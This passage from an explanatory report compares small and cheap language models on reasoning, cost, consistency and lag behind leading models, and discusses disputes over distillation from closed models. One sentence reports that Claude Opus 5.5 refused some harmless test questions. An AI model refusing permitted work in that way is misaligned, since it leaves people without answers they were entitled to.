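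Boizard and colleagues asked whether a developer should teach a small model to reason or train a larger one to answer directly. A 3B student with reasoning scored 55.4 on open-ended mathematics, while a 14B student without it scored 53.6. But reasoning models wrote at least seven times as much as ordinary models of the same size, and at seven times the length, the 3B model uses 1.5 times as much computation as the 14B model. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger model that answered directly was usually the better use of a fixed amount of computation. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only in models with at least 7B parameters.

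That comparison matters most for questions an ordinary model can answer. With reasoning, the 14B student scored 74.7 on the same mathematics tasks, and no student that answered directly came close. The smallest model that is cheaper in total therefore depends on the task and the score the user needs.

### Below one billion parameters

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model with 950 million parameters, trained at Meta. It scored 15.5% on AIME, or between four and five problems out of 30. Two larger open models, OLMo-2 with 1.48 billion parameters and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion, scored 0.6% and 0.3%. Chandra, a co-author of the study, acknowledges in *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the other two models had no special training in reasoning. He takes the gap as evidence that training matters more than size here.

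The more surprising result is that MobileLLM-R1 matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests with much less training data. It was trained on 4.2 trillion tokens before its reasoning training, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3-0.6B.

A score of 15.5 is still far below VibeThinker's 94.3. Alibaba's Qwen3 models also drop steeply at this end of the scale, to 10.7 on the 2024 AIME at 0.6B. About a billion parameters could be too few for contest mathematics, or it could be that nobody has yet put as much work into training a model of this size as Xu and colleagues put into theirs. The earlier claim that models of 3B or less learn badly from strong reasoners has since lost most of its support, so the present drop may not be a fixed limit either.

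### Thirteen trained parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes).

Their method is a much smaller version of LoRA. It adds an adjustment to each of the network's fixed weight matrices W:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

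U, Σ and V come from the weight matrix and describe its strongest directions. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices share. The 13 numbers therefore adjust the strength of patterns the network already contains.

The model still uses its other 7.6 billion parameters to answer every question, so the result doesn't mean that a model with only 13 parameters could reason. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about enough for the birth dates and other facts of four of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. 208 bits is too little space to write down the rules of arithmetic, let alone the English needed to understand a word problem.

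The experiments also suggest that the models already had the ability before this training. The larger the original model, the fewer parameters it took to get most of the possible improvement, and adjusting very few parameters hardly helped small models. If the 13 parameters contained the skill, they should have helped small models at least as much. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning gave 91%, but supervised fine-tuning on written solutions gave only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning makes the model absorb every detail of a text, relevant or not, while a reward carries very little information beyond whether the answer was right. They think the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

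The gain on GSM8K also depends on the starting point. In another set of runs by the same group, the untrained model is listed at 88.2%, and 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. On harder tests the improvement was clearer:

| Parameters trained | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

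Training just thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole network. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training, which would make the ability to solve them easier to bring out.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports this reading with a different method, steering a base model's internal values at selected tokens to make it reason more like a trained model. For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering about 5 to 12% of tokens closed most of the gap. Steering worked less well for distilled models, especially small ones, probably because distillation had taught them methods their base models didn't have.

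These experiments show how little a developer has to add to a 7B model that is already capable, but they don't establish how small a model could be and still become capable through its original training.

### The cognitive core

If reasoning fits into a few billion parameters and facts don't, developers could build a small model that reasons well and looks up the facts it needs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, helped popularise this idea under the name "cognitive core". Goedecke explains its appeal in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* Such a model could run all day on a phone. A model that sorts someone's email doesn't need the parameters that store the order of the kings of England, and when it does need a fact, a search costs far less than running a network large enough to remember it.

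VibeThinker-3B solves olympiad problems, though it has room for less than a gigabyte of facts. Li argues that factual knowledge and skills compete for the same parameters, so a model that didn't store obscure facts would have more room for skills.

Goedecke doubts that the two can be separated cleanly. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it more widely, and a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. Good reasoning may also depend on abstract concepts that only large networks form. He cites interpretability research by Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated a pattern for "dog" in a small model, and also patterns for "animal" and "pet" in a larger one.

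A model also needs some knowledge to look things up. It won't search for a theorem it has never encountered, and it won't search at all if it fails to detect that it lacks information. Chandra considers the second problem the main weakness of small reasoning models, which he thinks give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. He also expects large models to keep their lead on new types of problems and on very long chains of reasoning.

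Zhao and colleagues have some direct evidence on the role of broad knowledge. They trained networks from scratch on a collection of datasets, leaving out one at a time, and measured how well each network predicted text about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out a broad collection of educational web pages worsened predictions the most in all three areas. Leaving out Wikipedia made little difference to mathematics or code. Small models seem to need varied training text, but these results don't show that they need to remember the facts in it.

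To distinguish between the two views, researchers could train pairs of models of the same size on the same documents. One model would see the original text. The other would see versions in which software had replaced names, dates and other specific facts with new random ones each time a document appeared, so it would get as many examples of explanation and argument but have no stable facts to memorise. Both would then get the same training in reasoning and be tested on problems from unfamiliar fields, with every necessary fact supplied in the prompt.

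If the cognitive core view is right, the model without stable facts should do at least as well as the other, and perhaps better, because it has more free space. If reasoning depends on remembered examples, the model without stable facts should do worse, even when given all the facts. Repeating the comparison at 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters would test Goedecke's other argument. If both models keep improving with size on problems that require no outside knowledge, then reasoning itself needs the extra parameters.

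## How close cheap models come in general use

VibeThinker-3B matches far larger models on contest problems, but people who pay for a model usually want it for other work, such as changing a large program, using a series of tools, recalling facts, or answering a question correctly every time it is asked. Cheap models are further behind on these tasks. The size of the gap depends on how long the task is and who chose the test.

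### Amazon's Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, as a fast, low-priced model for programming and office work. It is still a large model. TrustList's *Ergo launch* reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them per token, more than DeepSeek-R1 does. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that Amazon also designs chips to run the model. This gives the company another way to cut the price. A low price is therefore not evidence that a developer distilled a model from a larger one.

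Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on nine public benchmarks and on three sets of tasks from its own businesses, which it kept out of the training data. The table shows seven of the twelve tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | Public | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
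| DeepSWE (programming) | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | Public | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |
| AI SWE (programming) | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Code quality | Amazon | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| Ultra-long tasks | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |

On the first two tests, Ergo has caught up with Opus 5.5. However, DeepSWE no longer separates strong models well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 69.2 on it, only two points below its successor, GPT-6 Astra, but on the ultra-long tasks GPT-5.5 scores 7.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 44.9. Equal scores on DeepSWE are therefore weak evidence that two models will do equally well on much longer tasks, where Ergo succeeds about a third as often as Opus 5.5.

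Of the two cheaper models, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks but loses to it on all three of Amazon's own tests. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to the public benchmarks, or Amazon's private tasks may resemble the work it trained Ergo to do, even though the tasks themselves were new to Ergo. Amazon's figures can't show which explanation is right, because Amazon chose the private tasks and ran most of the tests.

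On AI SWE, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task. According to The Rundown AI, Amazon says this is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which puts Opus at about $14. Dividing by the success rates gives about $2.20 per solved task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus, so Opus costs about 7.5 times as much per solved task.

Failures cost more than the wasted tokens if a person has to find and repair them. Suppose each failure costs F dollars of someone's time. The two models then cost the same when

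1.41 + 0.346 × F = 14.10 + 0.147 × F

which gives F ≈ $64, roughly what an American programmer earns in an hour. Ergo is the better buy if its failures take less time than that to put right, and Opus if they take more. Where automatic tests catch the failures, a user can run Ergo first and send only the failed tasks to Opus. That would cost about $6.30 per task, less than half the price of using Opus for everything.

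Retrying could help with the ultra-long tasks too. If attempts were independent, a model with a 20.5% success rate would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, the same as Opus has in a single try. This estimate is optimistic because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and someone still has to recognise the attempt that worked.

The discount also varies with the job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the software developer Adam Bien gave Ergo and Opus 5.5 the same task, turning a podcast transcript into titles, a summary and a list of links, with 25 tools and four subordinate agents. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, and Opus cost $1.04, three to five times as much. Both finished in about 3.7 minutes without significant tool errors. Opus returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, followed the requested format more closely, and asked before including a personal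 detail about the guest. Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one company was about to join another, which Opus missed. Bien ran each model only once, so another run might give different results.

### Asking the same question again

Cheap models lose more ground when they have to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four slightly different versions of one problem. The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to 18 models six times. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the estimated chance that four attempts would all be right is

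C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance of getting all 16 attempts right.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 204 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 5,162 |
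| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 13,351 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1,545 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 3,094 |

The last three are among the smallest models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer, although the companies don't publish the models' parameter counts. GPT-6 Luna is 23 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 67 points behind when all 16 attempts must be right.

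Some of this widening occurs because small error rates compound. But Haiku's mistakes are concentrated on certain questions. If they were spread evenly, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 6% of the time, not 42%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and half from questions where its answers varied. Voting over several answers can fix some of the second kind but none of the first.

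Misreading an image caused 73% of all wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, such as reversing a string, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. On arithmetic, sorting and rule-following questions, GPT-6 Luna got all 16 attempts right in 30.0% of question families, compared with 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

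Reasoning makes the small models more consistent. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 8.0% of families completely right without reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and a short chain of thought gave most of that gain. However, long chains reduce the saving from using a small model. Haiku wrote 65 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra, though the companies count tokens differently. In 2% of attempts, Haiku ran out of tokens before it answered.

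Size doesn't fully explain the scores. Google's middle model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 85.8% for consistency, while its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the more expensive Opus 5.5, partly because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions. The test exaggerates how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute scores, since nearly all the models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions.

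### How many months behind

Researchers also measure the gap as a delay, the time between the best model reaching a score and a cheaper model reaching it. They have done this for models small enough to run on a home computer and for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These groups only partly overlap, because some open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

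Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the first delay in August 2025. It calculated that the largest model that fits on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 has about 40 billion parameters, stored at roughly four bits each. It then fitted one straight line to the best scores over time of models that fit on such a card and another to the best scores of all models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

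| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The LMArena result fits this, though users also vote for answers whose style they like. The estimate also favors small models because it leaves memory for a text of only 8,000 tokens, while reasoning models often write 20,000. By Epoch AI's figures, the longer text would need about 15 gigabytes of memory instead of under 7, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters.

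For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months behind the leading models between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. To measure the delay, Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and finds, for each day, the most recent leading model that was not clearly better than the best open one. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the delay grew to six months.

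Later estimates fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind, which means the best closed models can handle software tasks 1.74 times as long. The estimate uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured in human working time. In cybersecurity, the best open model is six to seven months behind, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Ergo 177 days behind.

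All these estimates of the delay depend to some degree on public tests, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests. Leading companies also don't release some of their strongest models, which hides part of the gap. Kimi K3 illustrates the problem with public tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found its benchmark scores close to those of the best closed models but its behaviour brittle, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. The independent writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He noted that its scores came from running it at maximum effort, usually with far more tokens than its rivals used, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

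### The densing law

A related estimate asks how quickly the size needed for a given score shrinks. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the smallest number that a model from a fixed reference series would need to perform equally well. A 3B model that performs like a 6B reference model has a density of 2. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months on five common benchmarks. At that rate, the work of a 100B model would fit into 8B a year later. The rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models the researchers choose.

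Small models have improved much faster than this in contest mathematics. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, came out in December 2025. At the law's rate, a 3-billion-parameter model would take almost eight halvings, or about 26 months, to match it, but VibeThinker-3B did so on several contest benchmarks after about six months. The comparison is loose, because the law describes base models and V3.2 may not have been the most compact model of its day. Even so, it shows that a trend measured on one kind of test can't be applied to another.

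Factual recall at a given size hasn't improved at all, as Li's tests with obscure questions showed. In those tests, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 points to accuracy. A 3B model from 2026 should therefore recall about as much as one from 2023 and score about 30 points below a 300B model from either year. The gains per parameter described by the densing law don't close this gap, though a search tool can make up for some of it.

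### Laboratories that distil their own models

Much of the progress in cheap models comes from developers that own the teacher. Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models on its two largest ones. According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the smaller models, Flash and below, learn from a larger model's next-token probabilities. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google keeps only a few. For the open Gemma 3 models, it kept 256 per position, about a thousandth of the vocabulary, according to its report from the same year. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that it had not released.

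An owner can also have the teacher score the student's own attempts, and can repeat the process whenever the teacher improves. An outsider who buys text through a public service can do neither with most closed models. If Google still trains its cheapest models this way, the Flash-Lite result in Humanity's First Exam suggests that even full access to a strong teacher doesn't make a small model consistent.

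### The dispute over copying closed models

Developers can also train on text from another company's closed model, although the owner's terms of use usually forbid it. In a joint advisory issued in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and credit it with shorter development times and lower costs.

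DeepSeek had denied part of this a year earlier. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text by other AI systems. Their reply covers only R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't answer the advisory's wider claims.

Not all American companies want strict rules on distillation. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports an open letter in which the technology industry supports open models and asks policymakers not to confuse the legitimate technique of distillation with unlawful extraction.

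Open experiments strongly support the claim that a teacher saves time and money. In DeepSeek's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B did far better after training on R1's solutions than after reinforcement learning alone. Alibaba's 8B model did better with a teacher than with reinforcement learning, and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Neither company needed anyone else's closed model for this, but training on a closed model's outputs would work the same way.

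The claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work is harder to support. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of text a company collected doesn't show how much that text improved its models.

Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Eight of them came out after R1's first release in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, so they could have helped only with later versions. Three of those eight, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. These errors make it hard to match a particular teacher to a particular student, but they don't show that the accusation is false, since the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. The list for Moonshot also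 includes gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that anyone may download.

The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would have added little to the figure. At $20 per million tokens, which Bien gives as the list price for output from Opus 5.5, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000. The figure also leaves out a far larger cost, which is what the American companies spent on developing the teacher models.

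### What text alone can teach

Copied text may not be the main source of a leading model's ability, partly because text carries much less information per token than the teacher's full probabilities. Companies with closed models also usually hide the full chain of thought or show only a summary, so other developers have to reconstruct the reasoning or find it by reinforcement learning.

Training on text is therefore inefficient, but it can still be effective. The 4B student of Yan and colleagues beat R1's 32B student on the 2024 AIME after training on 50,000 written solutions. R1's six students trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, so the "billions of tokens" in the advisory would be plenty for the last stages of training. They would add very little to the first stage, because even ten billion tokens is about 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for the initial training of Qwen3-0.6B,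 its smallest model.

Kimi K3 fits this division. The advisory alleges that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of text from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, so text from Fable 5 came too late for the initial training of a model that size. Mowshowitz judges K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the leaders in the later stages of training than in the first. Moonshot's own reinforcement learning would also produce that pattern.

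K3's weak spots are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. The British and American government institutes that test AI models found it significantly below the newest leading models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because closed models refuse many such requests and so supply few examples to learn from. But a developer that had spent less effort on cybersecurity would get the same result, and in Barry's figures, open models in general are further behind on cybersecurity than on the broad indexes.

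To measure how much the teacher contributed, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, with and without the copied text, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's test with the 32B model came close to this, but with its own teacher and a much smaller student. For the models in the dispute, only the accused companies have the base models and training data to run the comparison. Access to American models probably saved these companies time and money, but until one of them publishes such a comparison, the evidence can't show how much of their models' ability came from that access.
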